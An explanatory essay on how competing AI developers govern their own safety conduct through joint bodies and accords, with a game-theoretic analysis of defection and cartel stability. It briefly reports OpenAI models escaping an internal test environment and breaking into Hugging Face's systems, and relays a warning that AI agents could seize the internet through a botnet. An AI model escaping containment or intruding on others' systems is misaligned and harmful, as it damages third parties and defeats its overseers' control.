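# Joint safety bodies of competing AI developers: authority, enforcement and defection

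## What a narrow-mandate joint body is and what counts as defection

A joint safety body is an organisation, or a standing agreement, through which competing AI developers govern some of their own conduct. Its members are frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models among the most capable yet built. The body deals with one matter, such as how members test a new model before they release it. The members otherwise still compete for customers, researchers, computing power and investors, so each has a continuing reason to do less than it promised.

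### Why competitors would bind themselves

Suppose a developer gives a model to outside testers before release and waits two months for their findings. If every developer does this, their relative positions change little and the public gets better-tested models. If only one does, it gives its rivals a two-month lead. Each developer may therefore sincerely prefer that all of them do the testing, but still skip it for fear that a rival will.

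Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then researchers at OpenAI, described responsible AI development as a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). All the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, yet each believes it does better by defecting. When every company cuts its spending on safety, they argue, each ends up in roughly the position it would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. Because this leaves the companies themselves worse off, they have their own reason to want a rule that binds everyone.

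Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the argument holds only if coming first brings at least a moderate advantage. Sometimes it doesn't, because a latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from how the market and regulators react. They also ask why drug companies, which gain from speed too, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers already penalize drug companies for their failures. A joint body is therefore one remedy among several. Whether a developer gains by skipping a precaution also depends on what the others do next, which game theorists study as a repeated game.

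By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories acknowledged that no single lab could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The petition is good evidence of what insiders believe but weaker evidence of what their employers would do, since a company that asks for everyone to slow down gives up nothing until the others agree.

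### Mandate, authority and enforcement

A member of a joint body is a developer that has accepted the body's rules. The body's mandate is the set of matters it may deal with, and a narrow mandate covers only one, such as safety standards. Authority is what the body may do to members within its mandate. A weak body may only advise members, while a stronger one may also write rules, inspect members, publish its findings, and fine or expel members. Enforcement is the use of that authority to make members keep the rules, and it requires a way to discover breaches and a way to penalize them.

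A joint body with a narrow mandate can have far more power over its members than one with a broad mandate. For example, a body that deals only with whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon might be able to forbid a release until the model passes its test, while a body that deals with safety, jobs, copyright and energy use might only be able to publish recommendations. Formal authority may also have little effect in practice, as when a body can fine its members but has no way to find out which ones have broken its rules.

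A narrow mandate can still have large effects on competition. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can agree not to compete over safety spending and still compete in research and development, a mixture sometimes called "coopetition". That separation is easy to maintain in a rule about reporting accidents but much harder in a rule about speed. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on both common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Such limits are safety rules, but they also govern what these companies compete over hardest. Amodei conceded that some of this coordination is legally difficult and will need government support.

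The definition includes standing agreements as well as organisations because developers can bind themselves through either. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) separates work through a go-between, such as the industry non-profit Frontier Model Forum, from direct deals between labs. He thinks a go-between can help with general principles, joint messages to policymakers and some exchange of information, while direct deals can include binding commitments and closer technical work. Felstead is giving a lawyer's judgement of what each route makes possible, and he does not compare how the two have performed.

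Only some of the collaborations on Felstead's list restrict what each party may do. An agreement to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold does this, while sharing computing power for safety research is a joint project that restricts nobody. Testing each other's models can be either. Two companies that test each other's models once, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot exercise, have run a joint project. If they promised to open every future model to each other's testers before release, they would have a rule that either company could break.

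### Neighbouring forms of organisation

A trade association represents an industry to governments and the public and provides services to its members. It may publish safety advice, which members are free to ignore. If it makes a code of conduct binding on them, it becomes a joint body for the matters the code covers.

A technical standards organisation writes specifications that anyone is free to adopt or ignore, such as a common method for measuring whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. A joint body could be based on the same specification, but only after a group of developers had promised one another to follow it.

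In a merger the companies stop being rivals, so no separate member is left to defect. In a joint venture the parents stay separate but build or sell something together. OpenAI's charter, which Felstead and Askell and colleagues each quote, promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. That promise is closer to a merger than to a joint body. A joint body requires much less, since its members only have to follow the same rule while they compete.

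A government regulator's authority does not rest on consent. Under the outline for legislation that Amodei published at the end of November 2026, the government could block models it judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* (2026). A developer could not escape such a power by resigning. A self-regulatory organisation falls between a regulator and a private club. It is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry, sometimes with statutory powers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing one for AI in September 2026, modelled on the body that oversees American brokers, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

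Parallel promises by separate developers can look like a joint body from outside because both can produce the same behaviour. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with lasting, employee-like access to its systems and staff. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. If it had cut that delay to three weeks, it would have disappointed people who believed the announcement, but it would not have broken any agreement with OpenAI or Google.

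Such promises can arguably achieve much of what a joint body would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice, attracts recruits by doing so, and thereby pushes its competitors to copy it. His evidence is his own experience of hiring. He also asks for legislation in the essay, so he evidently doesn't expect imitation to be enough.

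Companies can also sign a common text without creating a body to monitor it. In November 2026 ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere, joined six governments in a declaration on AI safety and security. The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that it was not yet clear how the signatories would enforce this. The Dumfries House Principles for AI, which King Charles III launched in London on 4 December with executives from several leading developers present, require even less. They were not designed to shape a future regulatory system, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). A company can break a promise in texts like these,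 but no one has the authority to establish that it did or to respond.

### Five kinds of conduct

Defection is a member's failure to keep a commitment to the other members. It can take different forms. Suppose five developers agree to give outside testers thirty days with every new model before release, and any of them may leave the agreement on six months' notice.

Open exit is the most visible form of defection. For example, a member might announce that it is leaving the body in the week its strongest model is ready, then release the model the next day.

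In a hidden breach, a member stays in the body and pretends to comply. For example, it might report thirty days of testing when the testers had an older, less capable version of the model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the equivalent among states, which may sign a safety agreement and carry on in secret through classified programmes or private companies.

A member can defect without lying, by delaying testers' access. For example, it might say it is still building the secure system they will use, postpone the opening date three times, and release two models in the meantime.

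A member can also loosen or reinterpret the rule. For example, it might call its next model an "update" to the last one and say the thirty days apply only to new models. Like the member that delays, it can publicly claim to be keeping its word, so the others have to refute that claim before they can call it a defector. If all five members voted under their own procedures to cut the thirty days to ten, none of them would have defected against the others, though the public might still feel cheated.

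Askell and colleagues point out that a company may defect without meaning to, because it fails to foresee the consequences of spending very little on safety. In the invented case, an overworked team might send the testers the wrong version by mistake. That would still break the commitment, though a sensible body would treat the mistake differently from the lie.

The remaining case is a developer that never joins. A sixth developer, which signed nothing, tests its model for three days and releases it. It is an outsider and hasn't defected, because it promised nothing. The members have no claim on it and cannot expel it. It may have respectable reasons for staying out. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, CNA reported. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. Two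 months later Cohere signed the international declaration.

For the members, though, an outsider does much the same damage as a member that cheats. While they wait out their thirty days, their customers can go to the sixth developer, and the public is exposed to its barely tested model. The longer this continues, the more reason the members have to leave. Askell and colleagues use "defect" more widely, for any company in the race that lets its investment in responsible development fall below an acceptable level. By that definition the sixth developer defects, even though it promised nothing. Their definition is suited to assessing how dangerous the race is, but deciding what a body may do to a company also requires asking what the company promised, since the body's authority comes from that promise.

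### Two hard cases

Suppose the agreement requires "adequate testing" without specifying a number of days. A member that used to test each model for thirty days could cut this to four without violating the wording of the agreement. Askell and colleagues warn that when an agreement is unclear, there may be no bright line between defection and compliance to which the other companies can respond.

Cutting testing from thirty days to four does not by itself show that a member has defected. The testers may have automated their work and now find in four days everything they used to find in thirty. Or the member may have dropped the slow part, in which people spend weeks trying to get dangerous help from the model. A reasonable standard is whether the shorter procedure would still find what the members adopted the rule to find. If it wouldn't, the member has defected, whatever the rule's wording.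 But rivals would be judging whether the procedure served that purpose. They could call any efficient competitor a defector, and no member could be sure in advance that it was complying. That is a good reason to write the content of the tests into the rule and to let someone other than the competitors interpret it.

A member that gives its six months' notice, submits every model to the testers until the last day, and then leaves has not defected. It promised to follow the rule while it was a member and to give warning before leaving, and it did both. Once it leaves, it has the same effect on the remaining members as any other outsider, but they have had six months to decide whether to go on without it. The length of the notice period therefore matters a great deal. If the agreement had required only one day's notice, the member that walked out in the week of its big release would not have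 broken the agreement either, and the term "defection" would be much less useful.

### Why unions of states are a useful comparison

States have made arrangements like this for centuries. They hand a few matters, such as defence or trade, to a central body, keep the rest, and go on pursuing their own interests against one another. In a confederation, the central body addresses the member states and depends on them to carry out its decisions. In a federation, the central body and the members each have their own powers, and the central body acts directly on people and firms. Historians can trace over decades how members of such unions paid late, ignored rulings or left, and what the central body could do about it. The joint bodies of AI developers are too young to have such a long record. The comparison is loose, because new states seldom appear, while a new AI developer can start competing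 within a year or two. Sovereign states that form a union also usually have no government above them, whereas every AI developer answers to at least one.

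## The bodies AI developers have formed or planned, and their powers

By early December 2026, competing AI developers had one joint organisation operating, the Frontier Model Forum, and were planning another, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Six American companies had also signed an accord at the White House, and ten developers had signed an international declaration known as the Paris call. These arrangements differ in the powers they give over a company that does not want to cooperate, but so far those powers are very limited.

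### Powers in rising order

A joint body could have any of the powers below, listed roughly from least to most burdensome for a reluctant member.

1. Convene its members. A company that dislikes the discussion has lost an afternoon.
2. Share information. Members tell one another about accidents, attacks and dangerous abilities they have found in their models. An honest report may embarrass a member or help a rival.
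3. Write standards, such as a definition of an adequate test or of an accident that members must report.
4. Test members' models, with its own staff or with testers it hires. The body then no longer depends on what members choose to tell it.
5. Certify auditors, so that a member can't simply hire the most lenient examiner it can find.
6. Publish findings. Customers, investors and regulators learn that a named company fell short.
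7. Fine a member.
8. Expel a member.
9. Block a release until the model meets the standard.

Parts of this order are debatable. Certifying auditors could come before testing, since it takes far fewer staff and much less computing power. Fines and expulsion also depend on each other. If a member refuses to pay a private body's fine, the body's main recourse is to expel it, and expulsion is a penalty only if the member valued its membership. Only the power to block a release would keep a dangerous model from the public, while the other powers just make the release more expensive or more embarrassing. Members could grant this power to a private body by contract, but one of them might release its model anyway and accept the consequences, whereas a government can make the release illegal.

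*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes an early scheme in which developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. They resume only after they have analysed the danger and reached certain safety thresholds. In the first of the scheme's four versions, pausing is voluntary and backed only by public pressure. In the second, developers agree collectively to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor evaluates the models of several developers, all of whom have agreed to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the evaluations and the pauses.

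The four versions rank a developer's reasons to comply, and the list of powers ranks what a body can do. A body needs both the powers and members with reason to comply. If it could test every model but its members had never agreed what follows from a failed test, it could find a danger but only ask the developer to address it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum supports safety research, publishes advice on good practice and works with governments and academics. Its members' most concrete commitment is an information-sharing agreement, which the Forum announced in March 2025. They agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities in their models, threats from people who try to misuse the models, and capabilities that could endanger the public.

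The Forum can hold meetings, share information and write advisory standards. Its founders announced no penalty for a member that doesn't meet them. If a member kept quiet about an accident and the others found out, they could complain to it and perhaps share less with it in future.

Members can also share only what they know. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). During those days OpenAI couldn't have warned the other members, and a body that relied on members' reports would have known no more than OpenAI did.

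### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The same month, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He expected industry to provide most of the funding, CNA reported, because the organisation would need first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. He wanted the US government to back it, either as a public-private partnership or as a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, the brokers' body, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

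Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had held several working group meetings on an AI safety standards body since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The plan therefore predates Amodei's September essay, as The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also reports. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

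The three companies first wanted federal involvement. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) attributes the failure to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. Both explanations may well be true, since opposition from two powerful executives makes an administration more likely to divide over a plan. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already argued that the leading labs must set up a body even without government support.

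They now plan a private organisation, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李, who relays reporting by The Information, it would support outside testing of models before release and write rules on how developers report safety and security accidents. It would also specify how each lab should carry out its existing voluntary safety promises, and certify independent auditors.

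The third of these functions has received little attention but could be important. If the Authority turned vague promises, such as a promise to test "adequately", into measurable benchmarks, outsiders could at least tell whether a company had met them. But the Authority would be writing those benchmarks for the companies that created it, and they might prefer easy ones.

The working group has not settled whether the Authority should test models itself, as Hassabis proposed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members of the group doubt that the center has the resources to test increasingly complex models and want to add further tests to its work, but nobody has worked out how the Authority and the center would divide the testing.

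Membership is also undecided. The Authority would define which models are advanced enough to need evaluation. The planners don't expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round, though the Authority's standards might apply to them later if their models become capable enough. It is unclear how the standards would apply to Meta, since it would not be a member.

Stan notes that nobody has set out the Authority's enforcement powers. The comparison with FINRA is therefore incomplete, because FINRA can fine and expel brokers and works under a federal statute. According to current reports, the Authority would write standards, certify auditors and possibly test models. That could provide the common auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but no report mentions an agreement to pause if a model fails.

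The choice of leaders may indicate how independent the Authority would be. Candidates under discussion include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the non-profit evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the federal testing centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano would be advising on rules for a company he has a tie to, and METR could seek certification from a body that its own head advises. Accounts differ on how far the search has gone. ETV Bharat reports that the companies are already approaching Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 cautions that nobody had formally contacted some of the people on the list.

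The Authority has probably not been launched. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), the report on which most others rely, stated that in late September the companies still had no chief executive and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. One news aggregator dated a formal launch to around the start of October, but a launch within about a week would have been very quick, and the reliable coverage contains no announcement of one. The aggregator most likely reported the planned launch as if it had already happened.

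A person who had worked on matters connected with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that such organisations may not solve the problem, and that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution. The Forum's record gives this view some support, since three of its four founders are now planning another body, presumably because the Forum doesn't do what they want.

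### Why Meta and Nvidia object

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat, Meta holds that no single public or private organisation should govern AI safety and that each company should answer for its own products. Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum, so it is evidently willing to discuss safety with competitors, but it resists a body with authority over its conduct.

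The concern behind this is reasonable, because three of Meta's strongest rivals would write the standard and decide which models it covers, and a rule that suits a company selling access to its models may badly hurt one that gives them away. Aidan Gomez of Cohere raised the same worry when he accused the big labs of forming a cartel. But individual responsibility doesn't remove the pressure on each company to test less when its rivals test less. Meta is also divided, since its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July staff petition, though Nolan reports that the petition did not yet ask any company to slow down.

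Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objects on different grounds. He regards AI safety as an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves and fears that regulation would slow innovation. CNA reported that he has also called recent warnings about AI "irresponsible" and suggested that they were part of a coordinated campaign. Nvidia's chips run the vast majority of AI systems, so slower AI development could reduce its sales. Huang also informally advises President Trump, which gives his objections influence in Washington.

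Huang may be right that engineers will have to solve the problem, but they need time to do it, and his argument leaves out how competition limits that time.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, days after the reports on the Standards Authority, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's new term for AI. The executives were Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk.

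*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have under the Accord. First, internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep them from hacking other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

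Zuckerberg and Huang could sign the accord without giving up their objections. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is very close to what Meta had been arguing all month. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

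Each layer of control operates inside one company. The auditor reports to the board of the company it audits, and the company does not have to share the results with the other five. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories have no common auditor or single testing method. If Google's auditor found that the company's monitoring had failed, Anthropic might never hear of it. Only the regular meetings are joint, so the Accord's only joint power is to convene the companies, though the meetings may produce standards.

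The Accord is also not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not explain what it would do.

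A hostile newsletter, AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, counted 308 words in the text and found no enforcement mechanism, named auditors, deadlines or consequences for a company that fails to comply. It argued that every signatory already had the four layers, and that the companies' real gain was a line suggesting the steps might one day become law. In that case, the six would have written rules they already met, and smaller developers would have to pay to catch up.

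The complaint about deadlines was fair in September but is now out of date. On 3 December administration officials met representatives of the companies, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, and the White House announced several dates (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and the companies "aim" to have their independent board committees meet by the same date.

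AI Central was probably too dismissive of what the Accord requires, since few of these dates would be necessary if every signatory really had all four layers already. The dates also make part of the Accord checkable, because anyone will be able to see on 1 January whether a company has announced its process. But only the company's own team, its board and an auditor it pays will know whether the controls work. A company that misses a date faces bad publicity and the president's displeasure. That displeasure may matter a good deal under this president, but only while he remains interested.

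### The Paris call and the Dumfries House Principles

Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral signed the November declaration, called the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with the governments of France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Besides the promises on testing, warnings and shutdowns, the signatories agreed to disclose their frontier models' capabilities and risks, and to develop and follow common technical standards. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, BetaKit reported, though they still can. Cohere may have found this text easier to accept than the American labs' plans because governments and smaller developers took part.

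The Dumfries House Principles grant no powers. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, published them as guidelines for responsible development after an earlier gathering of technology leaders, according to the Associated Press's *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026).

### Amodei's case for pacing the frontier

In his two essays, Amodei asks for much more than any of these arrangements can deliver. September's *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer of 2026 because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other is the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a more capable but no better behaved group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with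 a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He insists that every frontier company should act as though the incident had been its own.

Under the pacing he proposes, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argues that researchers could now use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk.

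The first two steps of his plan are embedded evaluators and coordination among companies in democratic countries. In the third, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He considers the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support on the day he published, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Hassabis replied that the details needed work and pointed to his own proposal for a standards body. None of them committed to a particular limit on speed.

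Amodei reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the time of the second essay, on 30 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI industry newsletter thezvi, calls the commitment excellent but says the labs have stopped short of giving evaluators the full access an employee would have, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Most of the other work under way at Anthropic is internal. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has postponed training its next model from November to January, has already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and he will extend it if he isn't satisfied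 by January. He calls the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

These steps are real, but they haven't yet slowed AI development at the frontier. Weeks before the essay, METR's researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Times Leader's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A six-week delay is small compared with that acceleration. Because Anthropic is acting alone, its competitors can also use the six weeks to catch up.

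That is presumably why Amodei spends much of the second essay on legislation. He proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) explains that the speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models, and the government could block the training, internal use or release of unsafe ones. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

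This is Alaga and Schuett's legal version, in which the state holds the strongest power. A private body could still have a role. If the government licensed outside organisations to run tests, a Standards Authority that already certified auditors would be an obvious candidate, and a regulator would then back its findings. Critics such as Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, think even this would be too weak. The proposal is so far only an outline in an essay. The arrangements that exist or are planned have the powers shown below.

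| Body | Members | Mandate | Powers | Penalties | State role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft; Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 | Safety and security of frontier models | Convene, share information, publish advice | None announced | None in running it |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders; rules for others undecided | Safety and security standards for the most advanced models | Write standards, certify auditors, support outside testing; own testing undecided | Not set out | None planned, after the federal scheme stalled |
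| White House Accord (September 2026) | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Each company's own controls and audits | Regular meetings on standards | None in law | President signed; White House announced dates |
| Paris call (November 2026) | Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere | Testing, disclosure, warnings and shutdowns | No body to exercise any | Unclear | Six governments signed |
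| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | No formal membership; executives of leading developers attended the launch | Responsible development of AI | None | None | Not meant to shape regulation |

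## When breaking a shared commitment pays

None of these bodies can yet impose a heavy penalty, so a member's main reason to keep its commitments is the fear that the others will stop keeping theirs. Whether that fear is enough depends on how much the member would gain from a breach, how long it could hide the breach, and how much it cares about what happens after the others find out.

Suppose two developers have promised to give outside testers thirty days with every new model. If both comply in a given quarter, each earns 3, in arbitrary units that cover everything the developer cares about, including its own worry about accidents. If one secretly skips the tests while the other complies, the one that skips earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both skip them, each earns 1. A developer that looks only at this quarter should skip the tests whatever its rival does, because 5 is more than 3 and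 1 is more than 0. Both therefore earn 1 when they could have earned 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called the labs' situation in July 2026.

The developers meet every quarter, so each repeatedly decides whether to keep the shared commitment. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2005) sets out the standard model for firms that interact repeatedly. A firm earns most when it deviates from an agreement that its rivals keep, less when everyone keeps it, and least when nobody does. Because the firms will interact again, one that deviates today may lose the benefits of cooperation later.

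### The compliance condition

A member receives R per quarter when all members comply, T while it is in hidden breach, and P after cooperation has ended. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a member values the next quarter relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it comes next quarter and 0.81 if it comes the quarter after. The detection lag L is the number of quarters before the other members learn of a breach. We assume that cooperation ends for good once they do.

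A member that always complies earns R every quarter, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. A member that breaches earns T for L quarters and P from then on, which is worth

[T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L] / (1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L, or, rearranged, when

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The left side is the weight a member gives to the time after its breach is detected. This weight grows when the member is more patient or the others detect the breach sooner. The right side compares the member's gain in each quarter the breach stays hidden with the drop in its payoff once the others know.

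With the numbers above, the right side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, the left side is 0.53 for a lag of six quarters and 0.48 for seven, so the agreement holds for lags of up to six quarters. Complying is worth 30 in total, while a breach is worth 28.7 if it stays hidden for six quarters and 30.9 if it stays hidden for seven.

Suppose that each quarter also carries a 20% chance that someone decisively wins the race, after which the agreement no longer matters. The chance that the race is still open next quarter is then 80%, so δ falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The left side becomes 0.52 for two quarters and 0.37 for three, and the tolerable lag falls from eighteen months to six. The lag shrinks because the members expect the agreement to matter for less time, even though their honesty and the rule are unchanged.

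The condition may overstate the tolerable lag, since real members might forgive a breach. If they resumed cooperation a year after discovering it, the tolerable lag at δ = 0.9 would fall from six quarters to two. A fine would lengthen the tolerable lag.

Cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree on prices, face the same problem. The economist George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that their members must enforce any agreement that one of them could profitably break. If members detect price cuts slowly, they can set a price only a little above the competitive one, so that undercutting gains little, or limit the agreement to areas where they can enforce it. A safety body could similarly ask for ten days of testing rather than thirty, which brings R closer to T, or regulate only what members can observe quickly, such as public releases.

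Stigler also showed how fast the risk of exposure grows with the number of people who know. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one secret discount, it has a 63% chance of hearing about at least one of a hundred and is almost certain to hear about at least one of a thousand. By the same arithmetic, a developer could hide a breach for much longer if only two engineers knew about it than if a hundred people did.

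### Prizes and booms

The end of the race makes the future matter less, but it may also make a breach more rewarding, because skipping tests may help a developer win. Suppose the winner gets a prize worth 100, and each quarter of hidden breach raises a developer's chance of winning by two percentage points. This raises T from 5 to 7 and the right side of the condition to 0.67. At δ = 0.72, the tolerable lag then falls from two quarters to one.

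Researchers have built such a prize into experiments. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies choose each round between safe development, which moves them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moves them one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies that always develop safely can each expect 59 in total, with 50 coming from half the prize and 9 from nine rounds of ordinary income. If developers see their own race like this, they might accept a rule that costs them some revenue but not one that puts the prize at risk.

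Fast growth can either strengthen or weaken an agreement. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) models firms whose demand rises and falls at random. In a boom, a firm gains more than usual by undercutting its rivals, but the punishment comes later, in ordinary times, and is no bigger than usual. The same is true in the testing example. At δ = 0.72, with detection after one quarter, a member complies in a normal quarter and even in a quarter when all payoffs double. If payoffs triple for a single quarter, the member gains more by breaking the commitment.

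In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms keep their agreement in booms by lowering the agreed price until none of them gains by undercutting it. Rotemberg and Saloner's evidence includes price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, both during periods of high demand. A safety body that followed the firms' approach would relax its rule when competition among its members was most intense, which may also be when their models are advancing fastest.

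All this assumes that booms are short. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of research on cartels, explains that the result reverses when high demand today makes high demand tomorrow more likely, because there is then more future profit to lose. If every payoff in the testing example grew by 12% a quarter, a discount factor of 0.72 would in effect become 0.81, and the tolerable lag would rise from two quarters to three. A developer that expects AI revenue to grow for decades therefore has much less reason to cheat than one that expects the next eighteen months to settle who leads, whose situation is closer to Rotemberg and Saloner's boom.

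### More members, weaker members and outsiders

In the simplest cartel model, n firms share the profit equally, and a firm that undercuts the rest takes all of it for one period before everyone's profit disappears. Keeping the agreement then pays only if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three firms, 0.75 for four and 0.83 for six. These thresholds don't carry over exactly to AI developers, because a developer that skipped its tests wouldn't capture its rivals' entire market, but the members of a larger body probably do need to be more patient. Cheating is also harder to detect in a large group, according to Stigler, because a secret price-cutter can take a few customers from each rival without any of them losing enough to become suspicious.

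Large cartels have still existed. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities caught after 1990. The cartels had 7.4 members on average, and one had 35. Many of the large ones relied on a trade association, and cartels that used one were less likely to collapse on their own. This is mildly encouraging for a body like the planned Standards Authority, which could also collect reports and bring members together.

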